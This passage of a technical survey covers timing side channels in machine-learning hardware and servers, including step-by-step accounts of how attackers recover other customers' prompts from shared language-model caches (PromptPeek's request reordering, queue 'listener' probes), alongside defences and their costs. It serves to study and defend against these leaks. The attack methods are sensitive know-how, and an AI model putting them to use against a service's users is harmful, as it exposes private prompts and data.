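They recommend the reset, which makes every program start with a cold unit. It adds little overhead at ordinary switching rates and stops the attacks on models, but according to the follow-up it leaves the Spectre channel open. Alternatively, the compiler could add dummy AMX operations to the shorter path, which, unlike ordinary padding, would keep the unit warm.

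Kalyanapu and colleagues reported the problem to Intel between May 2023 and May 2024. One co-author is an Intel researcher, and Intel Labs helped fund the work. In June 2024 the server maker Lenovo released a firmware update that removes the deepest power-saving levels, but the follow-up reports that the membership attack still works on the same machine. According to the project's website, NC State's *Gatebleed* (2025), later versions of Linux show fewer power-saving levels.

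In NC State's press release *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* (2025), one of the researchers calls the attack a proof of concept. The researcher expects that an effective fix will require redesigned hardware, which takes years to reach new processors.

### Why skipping zeros makes time depend on data

The attacks in the other two studies depend on the numbers being multiplied. Many numbers in a neural network are zero, because ReLU produces zeros and developers often set unimportant weights to zero to make a model smaller. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so hardware can save time and energy by skipping the operation.

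Suppose a layer needs 1,000 multiplications and the hardware skips any that involve a zero. It does 400 for an input where 60% of them involve a zero, and 500 for an input where 50% do. If the time is proportional to the multiplications done, the second input takes 25% longer, even though the network and its code are the same. Hardware that doesn't skip zeros would do all 1,000 for both inputs.

*SparseLock* (2023) describes an earlier attack on specialised accelerators for networks with many zeros. At the edge of an image, part of each convolution filter extends past the border and contributes nothing, so the number of non-zero results differs there. The attack combined this difference with timing to infer the filter's dimensions.

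### THOR: finding the zero weights

*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) showed that AMX also runs faster when it multiplies zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when none of the values were zero, 45,953 when half were, and 38,747 when all were. The all-zero run still took 72% as long as the run with no zeros, so the effect is much weaker than in the idealised example. If the time falls steadily between the measured points, going from 60% to 50% zeros would lengthen a run by about 3%, compared with 25% in that example.

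The researchers suspect a form of zero-skipping, based on the timing. They also found signs that AMX has its own clock, which takes time to match the processor's, and that this delay also depends on the values.

One attack finds which weights in a network are zero. The attacker sends the network a random pattern of zeros and non-zeros, then the opposite pattern, and compares how long they take. If the hidden weights are 3, 0, 5 and 2, the input 1, 0, 1, 0 gives two non-zero products and its opposite, 0, 1, 0, 1, gives only one, so the first should take longer. The attacker repeats this with many random pairs and counts, for each position, how often the slower input had a non-zero value there. In this example, that happens in more than half the pairs for the first, third and fourth positions, but in about half for the second, because an input multiplied by a zero weight never affects the time.

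After 5 minutes, the attack had correctly classified 60% of 64 weights as zero or non-zero, and after 50 minutes it had classified all of them correctly. Guessing would get half right if both kinds were equally common, so the early result is weak. The attack doesn't recover the values of the non-zero weights.

The attacker ran an ordinary program on the victim's server, possibly on a different core, and could send the model any input and time its response. The attacker did not need to see the model's output or share a cache with the model. Dizani and colleagues did not test the attack over a network.

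The victim network also had only one layer. At 64 weights every 50 minutes, recovering all 73,728 weights of the layer in the earlier cache example would take 40 days. Real networks would probably be harder to attack, because the attacker can't directly choose the inputs to later layers.

The timing difference was easy to measure only when AMX was in one of its cold states, so keeping the unit warm would help here too. Dizani and colleagues report that this uses 2.59% to 12.33% more power. They also suggest adding random delays and limiting how often a client can query the model, both of which slow the service's responses. They reported the attack to Intel in May 2024, and Intel confirmed it. Lenovo's firmware update did not stop the attack.

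### FeatureBleed: private data added to a request

Many online services look up extra information before they run a model. A client may send only a customer number, and the service adds that person's payment history or medical record. The client sees the model's answer but not the added data.

In *FEATUREBLEED*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) tried to infer one hidden attribute from how long the network took to answer. The attribute affects how many values inside the network become zero, and so how much work the hardware can skip. In one case, the share of zeros differed by 4% between two surgical procedures. The attacker first collects timings for people whose attribute is known, then trains a classifier to predict it for others.

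The researchers tested Intel's older vector instructions (AVX), AMX and NVIDIA's A100 GPU. The table gives the results on Texas-100X, a collection of hospital records.

| Hidden attribute | AVX | AMX | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical procedure, one of ten | 60.98% | 61.06% | 70.30% |
| Sex | 58.19% | 61.63% | 66.25% |
| Ethnicity | 74.57% | 74.86% | 80.07% |
| Race | 23.15% | 20.89% | 43.57% |
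| Source of admission | 41.40% | 43.77% | 50.87% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time for the procedure and 50% for the sex. On census records, the attack correctly identified a person's marital status from five options 45.24% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. On medical scans, it correctly identified the body part from eleven options 25.09% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing.

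These figures do not show how much the timing contributes. The classifier also received the model's answer and everything the attacker already knew about the person, and the paper does not report the classifier's accuracy without the timing. The best result was 98.98% for caesarean sections, which would be much easier to guess from a patient's age and sex alone. The paper describes this as 98.87 percentage points better than random guessing, but the actual difference is about 89 points.

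High accuracy for one group can also come with many false positives. The attack was right for 60.32% of widowed people, but its F1 score for that group was only 0.12. If 60.32% is the recall, only about 7% of the people it labelled as widowed were widowed.

Asher and colleagues say they made all their measurements remotely, by timing responses to their own requests. However, they do not describe the network, the distance or the background traffic, so the results are not good evidence of how the attack would perform over the internet. Typical gaps between attributes were 20,000 to 30,000 cycles, about the same as the random variation that Kalyanapu and colleagues measured over one network hop. An attacker can repeat their own requests, and averaging 100 of them would cut that variation to a tenth. The attack is therefore plausible at short range, and the attacker does not have to share a machine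 with the model.

Turning off zero-skipping would remove the timing difference, but the researchers estimate that it would raise the energy per AMX operation by 25% and double the running time. They prefer to delay every response until the worst-case time has passed, which slowed responses by 7.24% on average in the hospital test. Like the sleeping network in the padding example, this hides the difference from a remote client but not from a program on the same core.

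Intel and NVIDIA confirmed the findings. They told the researchers that they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, because the optimisations inherently affect timing, and recommended software defences.

### Chips in vehicles and drones

All three studies used server hardware. No one appears to have published comparable timing measurements of the accelerators built into vehicle or drone chips. In their follow-up, Kalyanapu and colleagues leave open whether other on-core accelerators behave like AMX. According to NC State's project website, preliminary tests showed similar power-gating patterns on the A100.

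The closest evidence comes from much smaller embedded processors. *Leaky Nets* (2021) used the timing of a zero-skipping network to reconstruct handwritten digits. The method works because most of each digit image is blank, and it failed on general images. *SparseLeakyNets* (Maji, Lee and Chandrakasan, 2024) used the same kind of timing to predict the network's answer. Nakai, Suzuki and Fujino found that processing time on embedded devices is related to how many neurons are active, and used this to prepare images that fool the network.

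If a vehicle's accelerator skipped zeros, a perception network with a fixed design would no longer take the same time for every image. Suppose the network needs 15 ms with no zeros, and zeros shorten its running time as they did in the AMX test. It would then process an image that produced 60% zeros about 0.4 ms faster than one that produced 50%. An observer as precise as ScheduLeak's could measure that difference. The observer could learn something useful about the road from it only if road conditions reliably affected the share of zeros, for example if crowded streets produced fewer than empty ones.

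Power gating would reveal less about a network that runs every 50 ms regardless of the camera input, because the accelerator would warm up and cool down on the same schedule. Power gating could still help an attacker who knows that a task delayed the observer but not which task. If the observer's next matrix multiplication is fast, the task probably ran a neural network.

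## Shared prompt caches in language-model servers

The FeatureBleed attackers timed answers to their own requests and learned something about data the service had added. Customers of a language-model service can use the same measurement to find out what other customers have recently sent, if the service shares cached results among customers. The timing difference comes from a cache that the serving software manages, usually in GPU memory, rather than from the CPU's caches or a network that does less work for some inputs.

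### What the server stores

A language model answers in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first output token. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which it uses to find and read the relevant earlier text when it processes later tokens. The server keeps these lists in a key-value (KV) cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

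A server can reuse the keys and values it computed for one prompt when it processes another, because in most language models a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can reuse its work on all 1,000 and compute only what follows, but if the first tokens differ, it can't reuse any.

Suppose prefill takes 0.2 ms per token, and a client sends a 1,000-token text followed by a new 50-token question.

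| What the server has already stored | Tokens left to compute | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matches | 1,050 | 210 ms |
| The first 600 tokens of the text | 450 | 90 ms |
| The first 601 tokens | 449 | 89.8 ms |
| All 1,000 tokens | 50 | 10 ms |

If the first token arrives after only 10 ms and the client has never sent this text before, someone else who shares the cache has sent it recently. An attacker can therefore confirm a complete guess with little effort, but working out an unknown text word by word is much harder, because each additional correct token changes the time by only 0.2 ms, which network delays easily hide. The attacker can't simply average many measurements, because the first probe puts the guess into the cache and every later probe finds it there.

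### Which services shared their caches

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial services in September and early October 2024. They controlled the victim and attacker accounts. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. The attacker then timed the response to a prompt whose first 95% matched the victim's. For comparison, the researchers also timed responses to completely new prompts.

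They collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions:

$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of responses that arrived within time $t$. If 80% of the prompts that may be stored get a response within 300 ms but only 30% of the new ones do, $D$ is at least 0.5. With 250 timings for each kind of prompt, a $D$ of roughly 0.3 was enough to pass the researchers' threshold, which allowed one false alarm in 100 million tests.

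Researchers detected caching at eight providers, and seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At Azure and OpenAI, the sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies had documented.

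The test shows that a cache was shared, but a spy would have to rely on far fewer timings. For six of the seven shared caches, timings measured by the client gave an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) between 0.71 and 0.90, where guessing would score about 0.5. For the seventh, Replicate's, only the times reported by the service were available, and they gave an average precision of 1.00. The test detected sharing in the two embedding services only after 25 victim requests, possibly because requests were spread across several servers with separate caches. A customer who sent a prompt only once would have been harder to detect.

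A timing test can fail to detect a cache that is in use. Gu and colleagues found no difference in DeepSeek's response times, although they knew from its reported count of reused tokens that their prompts were hitting its cache. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model was a decoder-only Transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model responded faster to prompts that had the same beginning as an earlier prompt but a different ending. A server can reuse its work on a shared beginning only if the computation for each token doesn't depend on later tokens, as in a decoder-only Transformer.

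Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out. The researchers also tried to recover unknown prompts but could not reliably detect one additional cached token.

### Recovering a prompt from the order of the answers

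Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, found a way to detect that single matching token. Their attack, PromptPeek, targets SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. When requests had to wait, SGLang at the time used longest prefix match by default, which first serves the request with the longest opening already in the cache. This rule makes good use of the cache, but it means one matching token can move a request up the queue.

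Suppose another user's prompt begins "The patient is diabetic", each word is one token, and the attacker has already recovered "The patient is". The attacker runs a language model on their own computer to get a list of likely next words, which become the candidates, and picks a very unlikely word, such as "%", for dummy requests. The attacker then sends a group of dummies, followed by the candidates and a second group of dummies, with each request asking for a one-token answer. The first dummies fill the server, so the later requests have to wait, and also put "The patient is %" into the store.

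| Requests, in order of arrival | Stored tokens matched | Order of answers |
|---|---|---|
| First dummies | 4 | 1st |
| "The patient is tall" | 3 | 4th |
| "The patient is diabetic" | 4 | 2nd |
| "The patient is asleep" | 3 | 5th |
| Second dummies | 4 | 3rd |

The server answers the correct candidate between the two groups of dummies and the wrong candidates last. The attacker adds "diabetic" to the recovered text and repeats the process.

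PromptPeek exploits a scheduling leak because the attacker observes the order of the answers, without needing to measure the 0.2 ms that the extra token saves. In ScheduLeak, the victim's running job delayed the attacker's, whereas in PromptPeek the text the victim left in the cache affects the priority of the attacker's requests even if the victim has disconnected.

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on their own server, which ran Llama-2-13B on a single A100 GPU. The table gives the share of prompts they recovered completely and the average number of candidates they tried for each. In the last two columns, the attacker knew the template and had to recover only what the user had filled in.

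| Kind of prompt | Recovered, nothing known | Candidates | Recovered, template known | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template with blanks (180 prompts) | 31% | 4,843 | 94% | 3,115 |
| Role for the model to play (153) | 78% | 1,502 | 99% | 1,234 |
| Instruction with a text (1,000) | 90% | 2,183 | 99.7% | 948 |

The paper's main success rates, 95% with no prior knowledge and 99% with the template, include prompts that the attack recovered only in part.

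The table's counts leave out the dummies, so the attack needs many more requests than the table shows. In one example, the attacker recovered a user's sex, age, weight and height with 60 candidates. The researchers sent candidates one at a time in these tests, and each group of dummies has to exceed the server's batch limit of 16. The 60 candidates would therefore need more than 2,000 dummies.

Most tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a single unpredictable one can stop the attack. When a prompt contained a Turkish sentence, the attacker had not found the sentence's first token after 1,200 requests. The attacker also had the advantage of generating guesses with the same model that the server ran. The attack recovered less text with more than 200 simulated users, who together sent about 0.8 requests a second, because new prompts pushed the target out of memory. Wu and colleagues did not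 test a commercial service, and a large cloud service may send the attacker's requests to a different GPU from the victim's.

### First come, first served also leaks

SGLang has since changed its default scheduling order. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) found that all the mainstream serving programs they examined, including SGLang and vLLM, now process waiting requests in order of arrival by default. This prevents the reordering that PromptPeek exploits, but they showed that a shared cache still leaks information through the queue.

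Language-model servers work in steps, each with a limit on the number of tokens it can process. When the server finds the beginning of a prompt in the cache, it skips processing those tokens, and every request waiting behind that prompt moves forward. An attacker can arrange the queue so that even a tiny saving causes a request to be processed a whole step earlier.

Suppose a step holds 1,000 tokens and takes 200 ms. The attacker sends a probe containing a guessed 16-token text and 100 new tokens, immediately followed by a "listener" request of 900 new tokens and then more listeners of 1,000 tokens each. If the server has stored the guessed text, it only needs to process 100 tokens of the probe, so the first listener fits into the same step and its answer arrives after 200 ms. If not, the two requests need 1,016 tokens, so the last 16 wait for the next step and the answer arrives after 400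 ms. Storing the guessed text saves only 3.2 ms of processing, but it changes the first listener's response time by 200 ms, which the attacker can measure even though that request doesn't contain the guessed text.

On an idle vLLM server with an L40S GPU, the first listener's answer took about 153 ms when the text was in the store and 304 to 309 ms when it was not. Sun and Xiao score the attack by its advantage, the probability that it reports "stored" when the text is there minus the probability that it does so when the text isn't. With one probe, the advantage was at least 0.985, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

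Other customers' requests disturb these exact times, so on a busy server the attacker sends a burst of small listener requests before and after the probe and counts the steps in which they finish. A 1,024-token text takes about 52 requests. When recorded traffic from a real service used up to half the server's capacity, the advantage was at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. The older method, which uses the probe's own response time, gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for 1,024-token texts at a quarter and half of capacity.

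In a more realistic test, a victim asked questions through software that looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had to pick which of four candidate passages the software had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% when it was at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

The attack confirms guesses but does not reconstruct unknown text. If only one candidate in 1,000 were in the store, the published error bounds guarantee only that at least 14% of positive answers would be right. With a single probe, the attack failed almost completely when the operator spread requests evenly over four servers with separate caches. Sun and Xiao did not attack a commercial service.

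### What servers do by default

According to Sun and Xiao, commercial services now share caches only within one organisation, workspace or account. This limit protects unrelated customers only if each has their own account. Resellers and relay services often pass many people's requests through one account, and researchers have found relays that merge their clients' identities. Clients of such a relay may still be able to probe each other's prompts.

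An operator who runs vLLM has to set up the separation between customers. vLLM identifies each stored block of 16 tokens by a hash, a short code computed from the block's text and everything before it. A request can include a salt, an extra value that changes the hash, so customers with different salts never match each other's blocks. Without salts, prompts with identical beginnings match even when different customers sent them. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates the leak as low severity, 2.6 out of 10.

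### What separate caches cost

Separate caches stop one customer from finding another's prompts, but each customer then has to wait while the server processes text that others have already sent. If every user of an application starts with the same 900-token instructions, the server in the example processes them once for each user, taking 180 ms each time, instead of once for everyone. It has to process them again if it discards the results before the user returns.

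The measured slowdown from using separate caches varies widely. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reported increases in the time to first token of 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama-2-13B and 8.3% to 38.9% for Llama-2-70B. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured a 44% to 46% increase in the median time to first token for a 14-billion-parameter model. Gu and colleagues expected the performance loss to be small because different users seldom send prompts with long identical beginnings. Such prompts are more likely in applications that give every user the same instructions.

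Selective sharing is meant to keep most of the benefit of a shared cache. SafeKV, the system in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing*, sorts stored text by sensitivity and shares only what it classes as harmless. In Yan and Zhang's tests, it kept response times for public prompts about as low as full sharing did. However, an attack that guesses the next token still succeeded up to 2% of the time when the classifier mistook private text for public. Sharing harmless text can also reveal something private, such as the fact that someone's question caused the software to retrieve a public medical leaflet.

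### Why added delay is not enough

A provider could instead share the cache and delay fast answers to look like slow ones. Yan and Zhang's Mirage lets the GPU finish early but holds the answer until a time by which about 97% of uncached requests would have been ready. It delays the whole stream of tokens equally, so the gaps between them don't change. To limit the slowdown, Mirage adds the delay only when requests contain more than one new continuation of the same sensitive beginning, which an attacker guessing word by word has to send. Median response times for public prompts stayed within 1.5% of those on an undefended server. An attack based on PromptPeek's reordering recovered 68% to 82% of the targeted tokens without a defence and none with Mirage.

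Sun and Xiao's attack exposes a weakness in this approach, although they did not test it on Mirage. They tested an ideal defence that made the probe look exactly like an uncached request. The listeners, which were requests queued behind the probe, still revealed the stored text with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99, because the server finished the probe early and started them sooner. Mirage also lets the GPU move on to the next request, and it does not delay the first new continuation. An attacker who needs only one probe to confirm a complete guess would probably succeed.

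Random delays have to be very long to hide the shift. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to delay every response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the length of the text and the arrangement of the listeners. In the running example, where a stored text saves 200 ms, customers would often lose more time to such delays than they save through sharing.

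Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to any defence. If an attacker's advantage is at most $\varepsilon$, and $k$ other accounts have sent a text, then sharing that text can reduce another customer's average response time by at most

$$R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the longest response time that counts, such as a timeout. The proof assumes that the customer stays within ordinary rate limits and that the other accounts don't reveal the text through their own behaviour. With a timeout of 1 second, two other accounts and an advantage of 0.01, the customer can gain at most 20 ms on average, compared with the 200 ms that the example's stored text would save. If the advantage has to be zero, the gain is zero too. The provider can still skip the repeated work, but it has to hold back every answer, including those to requests further down the queue, as if it had done the work, and only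 the provider benefits from the idle GPU time.

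## Schedulers that randomise or reserve execution times

A language-model server can hide a time saving by delaying its answers, because its customers can wait. A vehicle's scheduler has less room to add delays, since each one brings some task closer to missing a deadline. Researchers have proposed schedulers that start tasks at random times, that keep untrusted programs off the processor for a while after a sensitive one runs, or that fix in advance when each group of tasks may run. These schedulers protect against different attackers, so one that stops a particular attack may do nothing about another.

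### Random intervals between jobs

ScheduLeak works by folding a recording onto the victim's period, so it should fail if the victim has no fixed period. Chen, Sanyal and Mohan designed the ε-Scheduler to take the period away. Whenever a job arrives, the scheduler draws the time until the task's next job from a Laplace distribution, which gives an interval of length $x$ the probability density

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|x-\mu|/b}$$

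Here $\mu$ is the designed period and $b$ sets the amount of noise. Half of all draws land within $0.69b$ of the designed period, and one in twenty lands more than $3b$ away. The scheduler redraws any value outside the range the designer can tolerate.

Earlier randomising schedulers, such as TaskShuffler (2016), never allowed a missed deadline. They could only shuffle jobs within the spare time that the deadlines left, so they hid little on a busy processor. The ε-Scheduler is for systems that can tolerate an occasional missed deadline. Each job's deadline is the arrival of the next one, and the scheduler aborts any job that misses it.

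### What ε promises

The name comes from differential privacy, where ε limits how much an observer can learn from a noisy answer. Here the observer sees intervals. The schedule is ε-indistinguishable if, for any two jobs and any set $S$ of possible intervals,

$$\Pr[\text{interval after job 1} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{interval after job 2} \in S]$$

If both jobs belong to the same task, this hides which of several periods the task is using. If they belong to different tasks, it also hides which task is which, but that takes more noise. The designer chooses ε, and the scheduler sets

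$$b = \frac{2J\,\Delta\eta}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta\eta$ is the largest difference between the periods to be hidden and $J$ is the number of jobs the promise covers. A smaller ε means more noise.

Suppose a perception network runs every 50 ms in town and every 100 ms on an open road, and the designer wants to hide which. The difference is 50 ms, and protecting half a second means covering 10 jobs. If intervals from 20 to 150 ms are tolerable, the formulas give these results:

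| ε | Noise scale *b* | Average interval in town | Average interval on the open road | How much likelier a 50 ms interval is in town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 ms | 51 ms | 100 ms | about 150 times |
| 10 | 100 ms | 75.5 ms | 89.3 ms | about 1.7 times |

When ε is 100, a single interval is almost enough to reveal the setting. Lowering ε to 10 prevents this, but the network then processes about 13 images a second in town instead of 20. An attacker could still tell the two settings apart by averaging 100 intervals, which takes about eight seconds.

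This is why the guarantee covers a limited number of jobs. Chen, Sanyal and Mohan recommend combining the scheduler with regular security checks or restarts that interrupt an attack. The protected period in their tests was half a second, whereas ScheduLeak recorded for one second on the rover and about four seconds on the simulated drone.

The guarantee is also weak at the ε values they used. Over the protected half-second, an ε of 10 allows one explanation of the observed intervals to be up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as another. An ε of 1,000 allows a factor of $e^{1000}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. The ε-Scheduler therefore has to be judged by how it performed against actual attacks.

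### A rover, a video stream and ScheduLeak

Chen, Sanyal and Mohan first added noise to the motor-control task of a small self-driving rover and had it follow a loop of waypoints. They then used the scheduler on a Raspberry Pi that streamed video to a client 1,800 miles away. An attacker on the network between the two devices tried to identify which of five videos was playing from 30 seconds of encrypted traffic.

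| | No noise | ε = 1,000 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover's motor updates per second | 100 (design rate) | 65.06 | 10.22 |
| Largest shift in the rover's path | none (reference) | 2.7 cm | 5.7 cm |
| Video frames per second at the client | 29.90 | 25.87 | 9.23 |
| Tests in which the attacker named the video | 13 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

An attacker who guessed would identify the right video in 3 of 15 tests, so even the lighter noise stopped this attack. With ε at 10, the rover still reached its waypoints, but the researchers judged the video unusable.

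At that setting, both programs ran about ten times a second, although one was designed to run 100 times a second and the other 30. The noise was so large that the scheduler drew intervals almost evenly from the whole permitted range. If that range was 10 to 200 ms, the average interval would be about 105 ms regardless of the designed period. With this much noise, the designer effectively sets a task's rate by choosing the range.

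The researchers also ran ScheduLeak against 6,000 simulated task sets. Its average precision ratio was 0.498 with ε at 1,000 and 0.501 with ε at 10, the same as random guessing. Adding noise only to the victim protected it equally well. The scheduler took less than 6 microseconds to draw each interval.

ScheduLeak was not the strongest attack for this test, because the ε-Scheduler builds on earliest-deadline-first scheduling and removes the fixed period. An attacker who knew about the noise would look for another signal, such as a change in the processor's workload.

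### Looking for mode changes through the noise

STAMP is an attack that infers events from changes of mode. Cai and Phan ran it against their own implementation of the ε-Scheduler's noise. Their simulated task sets had 5 to 50 tasks on one to four cores, with average loads of 20% to 80% per core. Each set changed mode by starting or stopping tasks, or by changing their periods or execution times. The noise could set any interval from 1 ms to 2 seconds.

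| ε | Precision | Recall | Jobs finished on time, compared with no defence | Task sets that leaked only under the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.99 | 0.83 | 100% | – |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 83.1% | 2.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 53.9% | 2.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 23.0% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 15.0% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 14.4% | 14.1% |

The defence hid the most changes with ε at 100,000, where STAMP found 53% of them, but only 53.9% as many jobs finished on time as without the defence. With ε at 10, only about a seventh as many jobs finished on time, and STAMP found as many changes as it had without any defence, so the extra noise only added false alarms. The lightest noise seems to offer the best trade-off in this table, since it lowered recall from 0.83 to 0.65 and reduced the number of on-time jobs by about a sixth.

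A perception network that lost jobs at these average rates would slow from 20 images a second to 16.6 with the lightest noise, 10.8 with ε at 100,000 and 2.9 with ε at 10.

These losses seem to conflict with the earlier finding that only 1.37% of task sets missed any deadline with ε at 10, mostly because the researchers counted different things. In the ε-Scheduler, a longer interval also postpones the deadline, so a task that runs a tenth as often may miss no deadlines. Cai and Phan compare the number of on-time jobs with that of the undefended system, so jobs that never started also count as losses, and for a controller each of these is a skipped update.

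The two papers' values of ε are not comparable either, because the noise also depends on the periods. By the formula above, Chen, Sanyal and Mohan's simulations had a noise scale of 19 ms with ε at 1,000. For a task set with periods from 1 to 1,000 ms, the same method would give a noise scale of about 10 ms with ε at 100,000.

### How noise can expose a change

The last column of the table counts changes that STAMP missed on the regular schedule but found on the randomised one. Cai and Phan explain that noise can alter how the observer's jobs interleave with the others, which makes some changes easier to see.

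The two-task example from the beginning shows how this can happen. When the network needed only 8 ms, its run from 50 to 58 ms left no trace, because the observer ran at 40 and 60 ms. If noise moves the second observer job to 54 ms, that job has to wait 4 ms, which reveals the run. Over time, noise lets the observer sample every position in the victim's period instead of the same few. ScheduLeak's observer needed the right period to get that coverage.

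With ε at 10, this effect roughly cancelled the protection. Recall barely moved although 14.1% of the task sets became exposed, so the noise must have hidden the change in about 13.6% of all the task sets.

Some of the new detections may also be due to chance. Cai and Phan chose the detector's settings for each task set by checking which ones found the known change. If they repeated that search on the noisy schedules, there were more false changes that could match the known one by accident.

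Limiting each task's noise to a range around its own period lowered the share of exposed task sets to between 2.7% and 5.5%. However, a range wide enough to hide the changes still made many jobs late.

### Keeping untrusted tasks out of a window

An attacker who wants to overwrite a motor command has to act soon after the victim writes it. On ScheduLeak's rover, this opportunity lasted 8.3 ms. In *SchedGuard*, Chen, Kloda and colleagues (2021) leave the schedule predictable but stop untrusted tasks from running during this period, which they call the attack effective window.

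In the simplest version, the processor idles through the window. In the recommended version, trusted tasks may still run, but only code from the company that wrote the victim counts as trusted. The mechanism is part of the Linux kernel. Its threat model is an attacker who can run code and write to devices but cannot change priorities or take over the kernel.

If the perception network runs every 50 ms and a 10 ms window follows each run, untrusted tasks lose 20% of the processor's time. On the rover, whose control task ran every 20 ms, they would lose 41.5% to an 8.3 ms window.

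The delay can matter more than the lost share of processor time. When the processor idles through a window of length $\Omega$, a task with lower priority than the victim may have to wait through one window for each of the victim's runs. This adds the term $\lceil R_i/T_v \rceil\,\Omega$ to the task's response-time equation, where $T_v$ is the victim's period. The observer from the example needs 2 ms and the network ahead of it needs 15 ms, so a 10 ms window raises the observer's worst response time from 17 to 27 ms, past its 20 ms deadline. If the observer is a legitimate logging tool, the designer has to shorten the window to 3 ms or let the tool run less often. An untrusted task with higher priority than the network may also have to wait through a window, so a radio driver that runs every 10 ms could miss its deadline too.

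*SchedGuard++* (2023) extends the method to multicore processors and demonstrates it on a radio-controlled rover. Its deadline analysis assumes logical execution time, a convention in which tasks exchange data at fixed moments even if they finish early. That convention would also help hide a short run, because the path planner would receive the network's answer on the same schedule however long the run took.

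SchedGuard blocks the use of timing information but does not hide it. The observer in the example would now stop running for 25 ms in each period instead of 15, and this gap would still begin when the network arrives. ScheduLeak would find the gap as easily as before. If the network finished in 8 ms, the gap would shrink to 18 ms, which would also reveal the network's running time.

Chen, Kloda and colleagues claim protection only against attacks that follow the victim's run, not attacks that precede or interrupt it. *REPOSE* (2026), a paper on the overhead of security in real-time systems, notes that SchedGuard and similar mechanisms can substantially increase processor load. It also repeats an older criticism that randomised schedules do not stop a persistent attacker.

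### Order and timing between partitions

In aircraft and some vehicles, the scheduler divides the processor's time among partitions, each a group of tasks with its own time budget. A partition that overruns cannot take another's budget, but the times at which a partition runs can still depend on what the others do. Colluding programs can use that variation as a covert channel.

*Blinder* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2021) closes a channel that an attacker can exploit without a clock. Suppose a low-priority partition contains a 4 ms task released at time 0 and an urgent 1 ms task released at 5 ms. If no other partition runs, the long task finishes first. If a high-priority partition takes the first 3 ms, the long task is still running at 5 ms, so the urgent task interrupts it and finishes first. The order in which the tasks finish therefore reveals whether the other partition ran. Blinder holds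 the urgent task back until the long one has finished, so the order is the same in both cases.

A program with a clock could still see the long task finish after 7 ms instead of 4. *TimeDice* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) addresses this kind of timing channel by sometimes letting a lower-priority partition run first, at random, only when every partition can still receive its full budget in time. The receiver's delays then vary for reasons unrelated to the sender's message, which makes the channel less reliable but does not remove it.

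Cai and Phan did not test either system against STAMP. They argue that a defence against it must make an untrusted task's running times completely independent of the mode, which they compare to constant-time code. One way is to give sensitive and untrusted tasks separate, fixed windows and leave the processor idle when a sensitive task finishes early.

This has the same effect as the padding described earlier, but the scheduler enforces it. The windows must be long enough for the most demanding mode. If the network needs 8 ms on an open road and 30 ms in town, the scheduler must always reserve 30 ms of every 50 ms. On the open road, this leaves the processor idle for 22 ms, or 44% of the time. Enlarging the window only in town would reveal that the car had reached town.

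A single 30 ms window would also make the 20 ms observer late. The designer could split it into two 15 ms windows that start 25 ms apart, so that the observer never waits more than 15 ms. In town, the network's answer would then arrive after 40 ms instead of 30 ms.

Hiding core numbers from untrusted programs costs much less, but on four-core task sets it lowered STAMP's F1 score only from 0.93 to 0.88.

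### Delays that a controller can absorb

A task can meet its deadline and still steer badly. While a controller's new command is late, the motors keep following the old one. Sain, Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, model this by letting the old command act for the length of the delay and the new one for the rest of the period. For short delays, their model simplifies to

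$$x_{k+1} \approx x_k + T A x_k + B\left[\delta\,u_{k-1} + (T-\delta)\,u_k\right]$$

Here $x_k$ is the vehicle's state at step $k$, $u_k$ is the new command, $u_{k-1}$ is the old one, $T$ is the controller's period and $\delta$ is the delay. The matrix $A$ describes how the vehicle moves on its own, and $B$ describes how it responds to commands. As $\delta$ grows, the old command determines more of the vehicle's motion.

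They measured the effect with a control cost that combines how far the vehicle strays from its target with how strongly the controller corrects it. For three car controllers, they calculated the longest delay that kept every task on time and the longest that also kept the control cost within 5% of normal.

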